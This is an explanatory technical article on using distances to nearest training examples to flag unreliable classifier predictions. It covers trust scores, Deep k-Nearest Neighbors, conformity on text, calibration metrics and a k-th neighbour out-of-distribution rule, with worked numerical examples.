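# Distance to the nearest training examples as a warning that a language model's prediction may be wrong

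## How a prediction is scored for reliability

Nearest-neighbour uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for spotting predictions that a classifier has probably got wrong. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. A language model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts that the model treats alike have vectors close together. These methods store the vectors of the training examples and compare each new text's vector with them. If the new vector is far from all of them, or is among examples whose label differs from the predicted one, the prediction is worth checking.

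There are simpler ways to get a warning than measuring the distance to the nearest training examples. The model gives a probability with its label, which is somewhat useful by itself. Engineers can also rescale that probability, or run several models and check whether they disagree.

### One review, from text to label

In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) the pre-trained language model DeBERTa on 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, each labelled positive or negative. Given a new review, such as "Two hours long, and I would have stayed for a third," the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a special marker token in front, and passes everything through its layers. The last layer computes one vector per token. Hashimoto and colleagues used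 the marker token's vector, which depends on the whole review, as the review's *representation*. In a model of this size, the vector has 768 numbers.

A small final layer turns the representation into one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*. Say they come out as 2 for positive and 0 for negative. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum:

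p(positive) = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

So the label is positive, and the *softmax confidence*, the probability of the predicted label, is 0.88.

Reading this as an 88 per cent chance that the label is right is risky, because a classifier can also be confident when it is wrong. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a much simpler IMDb classifier. It got 11.9 per cent of the test reviews wrong, and its confidence on those reviews still averaged 74 per cent. Confidence did help separate right predictions from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest softmax probability as a baseline for later methods to beat.

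The baseline can be overconfident far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) pointed out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a trained network is one fixed function that extends beyond its training data, and that softmax can turn its output there into near-certainty. For example, if we ignore constant terms in the last layer, doubling the length of our review's representation without changing its direction gives logits of (4, 0) and a confidence of 0.98, although nothing in training may have looked like the new representation. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network for classifying handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 per cent.

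### Turning the confidence down

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image and text classifiers of their day were mostly too confident, and that *temperature scaling* corrects most of this error. The method divides all logits by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the review's logits go from (2, 0) to (1, 0), and its confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer to an even split between the classes, and one below 1 makes the prediction more confident.

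Engineers fit the temperature T on labelled data held back from training. They choose the value that minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that this is an easy problem with exactly one solution, provided the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. If it makes none, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 1. This can happen by luck when the held-out set is small, and the procedure then makes overconfidence worse. They mention a safeguard that amounts to forbidding temperatures below 1.

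Dividing by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest, so the predicted label never changes, and neither does accuracy. In a two-class task the temperature leaves even more alone. There the confidence depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

A larger gap gives a larger confidence at every temperature. Take our review, with a gap of 2, and another with a gap of 1:

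| Temperature | Review with gap 2 | Review with gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The first review looks safer in every row. An editor who sends the hundred reviews with the lowest confidence scores to a human reader will send the same hundred before and after scaling.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, because confidence also depends on how the runners-up compare with each other. An input with logits (1.8, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.75, and one with logits (1, 0, −12) has 0.73. At T = 2, their confidences are 0.55 and 0.62, so the order is reversed. The film reviews have only two classes, so temperature scaling can make the stated confidences more accurate but doesn't make errors easier to find. That requires information beyond the two logits.

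### Several models, or one model many times

One way to score a prediction's reliability is to use a *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained the same network several times, five by default, and averaged the copies' probabilities to get the ensemble's prediction. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the full training set in a different order. They also tried training each copy on a random resample of the data, which is standard with other kinds of model, but this made results worse, perhaps because such a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

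*MC dropout* gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time, running the same input through the network many times and averaging the outputs. This works with any network trained with dropout and requires no change to the model.

Besides an average prediction, these methods show how much the models disagree. Suppose two models both give our review a probability of 0.5 of being positive, or instead one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second each model is nearly certain and they contradict each other. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, describe a measure that distinguishes the two cases: the entropy of the average prediction minus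 the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures spread and equals 1 bit for a fair coin. The agreeing pair scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the contradictory pair scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

The formula is based on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues illustrate it with the Italian word *canali*, which the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli used for lines on Mars and which can mean either canals or natural channels. Without context both translations are valid, so the choice between them involves *data uncertainty*, which better training cannot remove. *Model uncertainty* arises when there are too few training examples to determine the model's parameters, and more data usually reduces it. In theory, disagreement between models measures model uncertainty.

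Ensembles and MC dropout both need more computation than plain softmax. An ensemble of five requires training and storing five models and running all five on every review. MC dropout avoids the extra training but not the extra runs. Hashimoto and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds for plain softmax on a test set of 4,908 sentence pairs, and 157.5 seconds for MC dropout with 20 passes. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, repeated only the last part of the network for each of 50 passes, and softmax was still about ten times faster. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. The extra computation also doesn't guarantee higher uncertainty far from the training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, found on synthetic data that neither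 method's uncertainty rose consistently there.

### Looking up the neighbours

The training data are another source of information, which a classifier normally doesn't use after training ends. To use them, an engineer runs every training review through the fine-tuned model once and stores the review's representation and label. These stored pairs form the *reference set*. When a new review arrives, the model computes its representation, and a search finds the k closest representations in the reference set, called its *k nearest neighbours*. Hashimoto and colleagues used k = 32.

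The search yields two signals. One is distance, such as the average distance from the new review to its 32 neighbours. The other is *label agreement*, the share of neighbours whose label matches the model's prediction. If the model predicts positive and 24 of the 32 neighbours are positive, label agreement is 0.75.

Distance and label agreement can reveal different problems. Suppose a film-review classifier is given a restaurant review, which is how Hashimoto and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar text. The nearest training examples may all be positive, so label agreement is perfect, but they may also be far away. The large distance is then the warning that the model is extrapolating. An ironic film review ("a masterpiece of the nap-inducing arts") may have many training reviews close to it, half of them positive and half negative. The distance is small, so only the mixed labels show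 that the model's choice was close to a coin toss.

More labelled restaurant reviews would probably fix the first problem but would not help with the second. More film reviews might not help much with the second either if the people who label them disagree about irony. The two problems correspond only loosely to model and data uncertainty, because nearby examples can also have mixed labels when the representation groups together reviews that any human reader would tell apart. Some scores use distance alone, some use labels alone, and others combine the two in different ways.

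All of them need a definition of "close". There are three common ones:

- *Euclidean distance* is ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the two vectors number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Between (1, 1) and (3, 3) it is √8, or about 2.83.
- *Cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their length. Between (1, 1) and (3, 3) it is 0, because both point the same way.
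- *Mahalanobis distance* runs from a vector x to the centre μ of a whole group, such as all positive training reviews, and allows for the group's shape: √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where the matrix Σ records how the group spreads in each direction.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of a group, relative to the group's spread in that direction. If a group's points have a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, a point 3 units to the right of the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and is ordinary, but a point 3 units above the centre has a distance of 3 and is an outlier. The method needs only a centre and a spread for each group, so it doesn't search for individual neighbours or use their labels as a separate signal.

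### Checking a score against the facts

Researchers evaluate these scores on test examples whose true labels they know. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished between how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones and how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. The two results can differ because a model trained on film reviews may label a restaurant review correctly and a typical film review wrongly.

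Ten invented predictions are enough to show the measures for the first question.

| Confidence | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of all predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 per cent should be right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size. With bins 0.1 wide:

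| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.132, or 13.2 per cent. The *maximum calibration error* (MCE) is the largest gap, here 0.25. Both depend on how the predictions are binned. If all ten predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.792, the accuracy is 0.7, and the ECE is only 0.092, because the top group's underconfidence now cancels part of the middle group's overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and Hashimoto and colleagues used 10, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

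AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the confidences rank the predictions. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven right and three wrong predictions above make 21 pairs, and the right prediction has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/21 = 0.81. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and AUROC is 1 when every right prediction has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

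The other measure of order comes from *selective prediction*, where the system answers only when its score is good enough. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) uses a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answered inputs against coverage, the share of inputs answered. One of the paper's image classifiers had an error rate of 29 per cent when it answered every input, and about 6 per cent when it answered only the half with the higher confidence scores. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so smaller is better.

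Admitting the ten predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, gives an error rate of zero for the first four, 1/5 after the fifth, and 3/10 after the tenth. The average of the ten rates, the AURC, is 0.128. Even an ideal score, which would put the model's three errors last, would have an AURC of 0.065, because full coverage includes those errors. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part to get the *excess AURC*, or E-AURC, which is 0.063 here. Hashimoto and colleagues multiply it by 1,000, which would make it about 63.

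A score can be well calibrated but useless for ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives an example. Suppose 60 per cent of emails are spam, and a model gives every email a 0.6 probability of being spam. The stated probability matches the actual rate, so the model's ECE is zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because identical scores give no reason to check one email before another. A second model in the paper is poorly calibrated but ranks emails usefully. It gives 500 emails a 0.95 probability of being spam, and 400 of them are. It gives another 500 a probability of 0.05, and 200 of them are.

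With two classes, temperature scaling can change calibration but not the order of predictions by confidence, because it divides every logit gap by the same number. On a two-class set of sentences from film reviews, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE from 6.63 to 1.84 per cent. The fixed order also provides a rough check on published tables. For IMDb, Hashimoto and colleagues report an E-AURC of 10.60 for plain softmax and 11.36 for temperature scaling, each averaged over five runs. The temperature can't have caused that difference. It most likely comes from variation between training runs, since both figures have standard deviations of about 2.8. A one-point improvement in E-AURC on this test is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

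Researchers also use AUROC for the second question, whether an input is familiar, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of right and wrong predictions. They often add the *false positive rate at 95 per cent recall*, or FPR@95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass. A lower rate is better. If 40 out of 100 restaurant reviews pass as film reviews at that threshold, FPR@95 is 40 per cent.

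That leaves a practical difficulty with distances, which is that they have no natural scale. A distance of 14 may be tiny in one model and enormous in another. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method for attaching error rates to predictions, deals with this by ranking. Take 99 examples that played no part in training and compute a score of oddness for each, for instance the average distance to its nearest neighbours. Then compute the same score for the new review. If 4 of the 99 are at least as odd as the new one, its *conformal p-value* is

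p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05

The added ones count the new review itself. If it comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its p-value will be 0.05 or less at most one time in twenty. This holds for any score of oddness, but a poor score will give ordinary p-values to reviews that should get low ones. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5 per cent chance that the label is right, and a review with a p-value of 0.6 can still have the wrong label. With 99 examples to compare against, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, however far away the review lies.

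## The trust score and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors: the first scores from labelled neighbours

Another way to deal with distances that have no natural scale is to divide one by another. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) does this with the *trust score*, which compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, a method from the same year, ignores the size of the distances and counts the neighbours' labels at every layer of the network. Researchers first applied both methods to images and tables of measurements, and soon applied Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to text.

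### A ratio of two distances

The trust score works with any classifier, because it needs only labelled examples and a vector for each. The vectors can be the raw inputs or the model's representations. Suppose the film-review classifier predicts positive for a new review. The nearest positive review in the reference set is 0.4 away, and the nearest negative one is 1.2 away:

trust score = distance to nearest other class / distance to predicted class = 1.2 / 0.4 = 3

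If the model had predicted negative for the same review, the score would be 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33. A score above 1 means that the closest training example has the predicted label, so a classifier that copied that example's label would agree with the model.

One bad training example can distort the ratio. If an annotator labelled a glowing review negative by mistake, and it lies 0.2 from the new review, the score drops from 3 to 0.5. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues first remove outliers from each class. For every training example, they find the radius that contains k examples of its own class (they used k = 10), then drop the fraction α of examples with the largest radii. The mislabelled review sits among positive reviews, far from most negative ones, so its radius is large and it is probably removed. The values of k and α made little difference, and Jiang and colleagues skipped this step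 on large image datasets.

Dividing the distances cancels their scale. If a second model's vectors are all 100 times longer, both distances grow by the same factor and the score stays at 3. But within one model, the division also hides how far a review is from the training examples. A review that is 120 from the nearest negative example and 40 from the nearest positive one also scores 120 / 40 = 3. If most reviews have a training example within a distance of 1, this one is far from all the training examples, but it gets the same trust score as a review at distances of 3 and 1.

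Geometry limits how often this can happen. Suppose the nearest positive example is 40 away and has a negative example within 2 of it. The new review is then at most 42 from a negative example, so its score is at most 42 / 40 = 1.05. A score of 3 at that distance would require the nearest positive example to be at least 80 from every negative one. Inputs that are very far away compared with the gaps between classes therefore have scores close to 1.

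Unfamiliar inputs can receive low trust scores in practice. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it on pictures of clothing. Images that a separate outlier detector flagged had an average trust score of 0.971, against 1.319 for the others. Softmax confidence was much less helpful, because the network often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99 per cent confidence.

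But a familiar digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 also scores about 1. An engineer who sees only that score can't tell whether the image is ambiguous or unlike anything in training, although the two raw distances would show which. The later method CONFIDE ranks such ratios with conformal prediction, which gives them a known scale but can't recover the distances lost in taking the ratio.

### What the theorem says

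Jiang and colleagues also proved that, given enough training data, a trust score well below 1 means that the model's label differs from that of the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which always chooses the most probable label for an input. A score well above 1 means that the two labels agree. How far from 1 the score has to be depends on a margin γ. With γ = 0.2, and ignoring the error from limited data, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement and a score above 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 implies agreement, while the theorem doesn't cover scores in between.

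A model can agree with the ideal classifier and still be wrong. If 60 per cent of reviews with a certain kind of irony are positive, the ideal classifier calls them all positive and gets 40 per cent of them wrong. A model that does the same can have a high trust score on every one of these reviews. Jiang and colleagues say that their theorem identifies unreasonable decisions and does not guarantee that the score predicts errors.

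The proof also assumes much of what one would want to find out, namely that whenever an input is closer to one class than to another by the required margin, the closer class is more probable. The assumption covers distant inputs too, so it implies that positive is the better guess for the review at distances 40 and 120. A language model's representations are not guaranteed to have this property.

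The theorem may also need an enormous amount of data. Before computing any ratio, the method has to locate the dense part of each class, and the bound on the error in this step shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of examples and D is the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions, halving the bound takes at least 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many examples. If the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, the surface's dimension replaces D. For a two-dimensional surface, halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many examples.

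### Better on small tables than on images

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small benchmark datasets with three kinds of classifier: neural networks, logistic regression and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They ranked the test examples by trust score, then checked how many predictions near the top were right and how many near the bottom were wrong. The trust score was consistently better than the model's own confidence at identifying both right and wrong predictions. It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two closest classes, which ignores the model's prediction.

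When Jiang and colleagues trained a network for longer on a small dataset of digits, its accuracy rose and the trust score's advantage over confidence shrank.

On larger image datasets, the trust score gave little or no improvement over the model's confidence. Jiang and colleagues tested it on representations from late layers of networks trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes of objects and animals). They call the outcome on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, essentially negative. They recommend the score for data with a low or medium number of dimensions. This is discouraging for text, since the DeBERTa representations of film reviews have 768 dimensions.

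Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, blame the number of dimensions for the weak results and add that searching a large dataset for neighbours is slow and takes a lot of memory. Random points show why dimensions could matter. The distances between points drawn from a bell curve typically vary by about half their average in two dimensions, but by only 2 or 3 per cent in 768 dimensions, so almost every ratio of distances there would be close to 1.

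This explanation is probably incomplete. Trained representations are far from random, and the trust score performed about the same when Jiang and colleagues compressed the late layers to 20 dimensions. Another possible reason is that late layers already group images by the class the network is about to predict. In that case, the nearest neighbours mostly repeat information already in the logits.

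Even when the trust score ranks predictions well, its value is hard to interpret because it is not a probability and has no upper limit. In a report published by the conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer pointed out that a trust score in the 90th percentile need not mean 90 per cent accuracy, and cautioned against using the word "trust" for a number that users would struggle to act on.

### Counting labels at every layer

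*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) builds on the fact that a network changes its representation of an input layer by layer. Early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges, and late layers to whole objects. If the network mislabels a picture of a panda as a bus, then at some layer the picture's representation must have moved from near those of pandas to near those of buses. Checking the neighbours only at the last layer would miss this change, because by then they are all buses.

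The method leaves the trained network as it is and changes how it makes predictions:

1. Build a reference set for each layer of the network.
2. For a new input, find the k nearest training examples at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine distance and k = 75.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's *nonconformity*.
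4. Compute the same count for a calibration set, which consists of examples with known labels that played no part in training. Papernot and McDaniel held out 750 for each of their digit datasets.
5. Give each possible label a p-value, which is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as large. The label with the largest p-value becomes the prediction, and that p-value is its *credibility*.

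Suppose a network has three layers and a film review has 75 neighbours at each. Of these 225 neighbours, 187 are positive and 38 are negative, so the count against positive is 38 and the count against negative is 187. If 300 of the 750 calibration reviews have a count of 38 or more, the p-value for positive is 300 / 750 = 0.40. If 3 have a count of 187 or more, the p-value for negative is 3 / 750 = 0.004. The prediction is positive, with a credibility of 0.40.

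Papernot and McDaniel also define a *confidence*, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, here 0.996. Confidence can be misleadingly high when the neighbours are almost evenly split. Suppose another review has 115 positive neighbours and 110 negative ones, and that such an even split is rare in the calibration set. The two p-values might then be 0.032 and 0.029, giving a confidence of 0.971. The warning comes from the credibility, which is only 0.032. In their experiments, Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on most inputs and concentrated on credibility.

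Like label agreement, credibility does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, so a restaurant review gets the highest possible value if its neighbours at every layer are labelled positive, even if they are all distant. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs having neighbours with mixed labels at some layer.

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also adds up disagreement from all layers as if it meant the same at every layer. Neighbours at early layers usually have more mixed labels, so 20 disagreeing neighbours may be normal at the first layer but unusual at the last. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by comparing the label counts at each layer with what is normal for that layer and class, then turning each comparison into a p-value before combining the layers.

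### Results on unfamiliar images

Replacing the softmax prediction with the neighbours' prediction hardly affected accuracy. On MNIST it went from 99.2 to 99.1 per cent, on SVHN from 90.6 to 90.9, and on a set of traffic signs from 93.4 to 93.6. Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. Some of these images were mislabelled, such as a 4 marked as a 9, and others were ambiguous.

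To test unfamiliar inputs, Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit networks images from other datasets, and digits turned by 45 degrees:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Average softmax confidence | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Printed letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | Objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

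Credibility is lower than softmax confidence in every row, partly because the scales differ. With ten classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10 per cent, but credibility can fall to zero. Credibility is also lower on familiar images. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the MNIST version for *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* and measured an average credibility of 66 per cent on ordinary digits, whereas softmax confidence on such images is nearly always above 80 per cent. Both averages therefore fall sharply from digits to letters.

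A score separates familiar from unfamiliar images well when the two groups' scores overlap little, which AUROC would measure and averages do not. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (Papernot and Frosst, 2019) provides some evidence on this by plotting how the scores are distributed. Softmax confidence was medium or high for a large part of the letters, while credibility was low for all of them, which suggests that credibility is better at spotting letters.

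These tests are about unfamiliar inputs, not errors: a rotated 7 is still a 7, and the network may get it right.

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors needs much more storage than a search at one layer. Papernot and McDaniel note that the first layers of their networks produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. At 10,000 numbers of 4 bytes each, the 60,000 MNIST training images would take up 2.4 gigabytes for a single layer. To save time, they used an approximate search that sorts similar vectors into groups and compares a new vector only with those in its group.

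### Conformity on text

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to text classifiers. They wanted to know which words a prediction depends on, and they thought softmax confidence was too unreliable for this.

Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of network that were common before models like DeBERTa. They used a BiLSTM, which processes a sentence word by word in both directions, and a convolutional network, which processes runs of three to five words. Sentences differ in length, but a neighbour search needs vectors of a fixed size. They therefore took the BiLSTM's state after the last word and, for the convolutional network, the largest value of each feature over the whole sentence.

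Wallace and colleagues' *conformity score* measures label agreement across all layers, as the share of nearest neighbours that belong to the predicted class. The film review with 187 positive neighbours out of 225 has a conformity of 0.83. Unlike credibility, conformity needs no calibration set. Another difference is that they stored the model's own predictions for the training examples as labels. A training sentence that the model misclassifies therefore counts towards the wrong class, and conformity measures agreement with how the model classifies similar sentences.

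They tested six tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), the sentiment of customer reviews, the topic of questions, the polarity of opinions, whether a sentence is subjective, and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). On the first five, switching from softmax to 75 neighbours per layer changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points:

| Model | SST | Customer reviews | Question topics | Opinions | Subjectivity |
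|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 86.7 | 82.7 | 91.5 | 88.9 | 94.8 |
| BiLSTM, neighbours | 86.6 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 88.6 | 94.9 |
| Convolutional, softmax | 85.7 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| Convolutional, neighbours | 85.8 | 83.4 | 92.4 | 88.7 | 93.1 |

On SNLI, the BiLSTM went from 81.2 to 81.0 per cent.

To find the important words, Wallace and colleagues removed one word at a time and measured how much the conformity fell. They compared this with the fall in softmax confidence, and with a gradient method that estimates the effect of removing a word without removing it. In SST test sentences, which average about 20 words, the conformity method marked an average of 3.65 words as important, compared with 5.32 for the gradient method and 5.79 for confidence.

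Conformity also better handled words whose meaning depends on context. In "talented and terribly charismatic", the word "terribly" is praise. Wallace and colleagues made 66 positive sentences with phrases like "terribly impressive" and used each method to rank the words in each sentence from most to least negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with confidence and 1.1 with the gradient method, which nearly always ranked it as the most negative word.

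This neatness probably comes partly from counting neighbours' labels. Removing an unimportant word shifts the representation slightly, which changes the softmax confidence but leaves the conformity score the same if the neighbours' labels don't change. Wallace and colleagues noticed a downside to this. When a review expresses its praise in four ways, removing any one of them leaves the neighbours positive, so the method may mark no word as important.

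The explanations were useful for finding shortcuts in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to follow from the first, contradict it or do neither, and they often used words like "sleeping" to make a contradiction. A model can learn to predict a contradiction from that word alone. In contradictions that contained "sleeping", the word's average importance rank was 1.64 with conformity and 2.34 with confidence, where 1 is the most important. For "no", the ranks were 2.53 and 5.74.

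Temperature scaling did not improve the explanations based on confidence. It lowers the model's confidence on both the full sentence and the shortened one, so it doesn't help show which word mattered.

For SST and SNLI, Wallace and colleagues found no neighbours that made sense to a human reader as reasons for the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel had shown that neighbours can help explain predictions on images. When a network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", the nearest training images showed basketball players, often with a similar ball in the air. Cropping the ball out of the photograph changed the label.

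These experiments show that neighbours can replace softmax on text without hurting accuracy, and that the words that affect conformity are sensible ones. They are only indirect evidence that conformity can catch errors, because Wallace and colleagues did not compare conformity on right and wrong predictions.

### Deliberately altered images

Papernot and McDaniel also proposed their method as a defence against *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly to make a model mislabel them. Softmax confidence is often very high on such inputs, but Papernot and McDaniel expected credibility to be low, because at early layers the neighbours of an altered image should still come from its true class.

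This worked to some extent against three standard ways of altering images. The plain networks got between 0.7 and 27 per cent of the altered images right, and the neighbour method got between 14 and 94 per cent, depending on the dataset and the type of alteration. Most of the neighbour method's errors had low credibility.

A harder test is to alter the images specifically to fool the neighbour method. Sitawarin and Wagner did this on MNIST, assuming an attacker who knows the network, the training data and the calibration set. Small changes to the images reduced the method's accuracy from 98.8 to 17.4 per cent. The successful alterations had an average credibility of only 0.10. Rejecting every prediction with credibility below 0.10 would catch most of them, but 28 per cent would still be accepted, or 43 per cent when the changes were somewhat larger. The same threshold would also reduce accuracy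 on unaltered digits from 98.83 to 91.15 per cent, because it would reject many correct predictions.

Some ordinary images are rejected because of how p-values work. A threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about a tenth of them, and higher thresholds can reject more. *AdvKnn* (2019) describes altered images with an average credibility of 0.46. In its tests, a threshold of 0.5 caught 71 per cent of altered images but also rejected 48 per cent of ordinary ones, too many for most uses.

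Papernot and Frosst objected that an attack succeeds only if the altered image also has high credibility, and that most of Sitawarin and Wagner's images did not. They added that some of the altered digits were ambiguous even to people, such as a 3 whose loops had closed to make an 8. This objection is a fair reply to the drop in accuracy, but a less fair one to the images that passed the threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to make credibility as high as possible, and the *AdvKnn* result suggests that an attacker who tries can do much better. Both sides agree that credibility is still a better warning than softmax confidence.

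An engineer can still use credibility as a partial filter by sending predictions with low credibility to a person. The threshold roughly determines in advance how many ordinary inputs will be rejected. The engineer should expect a determined attacker to get some inputs past the filter.

Changing how the network learns may make the filter stronger. Papernot and Frosst describe a training objective that pulls examples of different classes closer together in the hidden layers, while the output layer still learns to tell them apart. On SVHN, this made credibility follow accuracy more closely on altered images and made pictures of objects and animals easier to separate from house numbers, although one would expect it to make neighbours less useful. They suggest that the hidden layers then rely less on features specific to one class, so an unfamiliar image is less likely to land inside a class's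 cluster. However, the network must be trained with the new objective from the start, whereas the original method can be added to an already trained network.

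## Distance without labels: the k-th neighbour rule and density-aware calibration

The trust score and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors both lose the absolute distance to the training data. Other methods use that distance and ignore the neighbours' labels. The simplest flags any input that is too far from the training data. Density-aware calibration instead lowers the model's confidence gradually as the same distance grows.

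### The k-th neighbour rule

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed this rule for image classifiers:

1. Take each training example's representation from just before the output layer and divide it by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Do the same for the new input and find its distance to the k-th nearest training vector.
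3. Flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold, set so that 95 per cent of familiar data pass.

If k = 3 and the training reviews nearest to a new film review are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31 away, the rule uses the third distance, 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the new review would pass.

Engineers can set the threshold using only familiar data, which helps because they seldom know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. These data must be separate from the reference set, because every training example is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero.

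Dividing by the length (normalisation) turned out to be essential. It lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that networks tend to give familiar images longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the nearest training vector is (10, 0), a familiar image has the vector (6, 8) and an unfamiliar one has (3, 5). Their distances to the training vector are 8.9 and 8.6, so the unfamiliar image looks closer. After normalisation the distances are 0.89 and 0.99, which is the right order. (For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both measures pick the same neighbours.)

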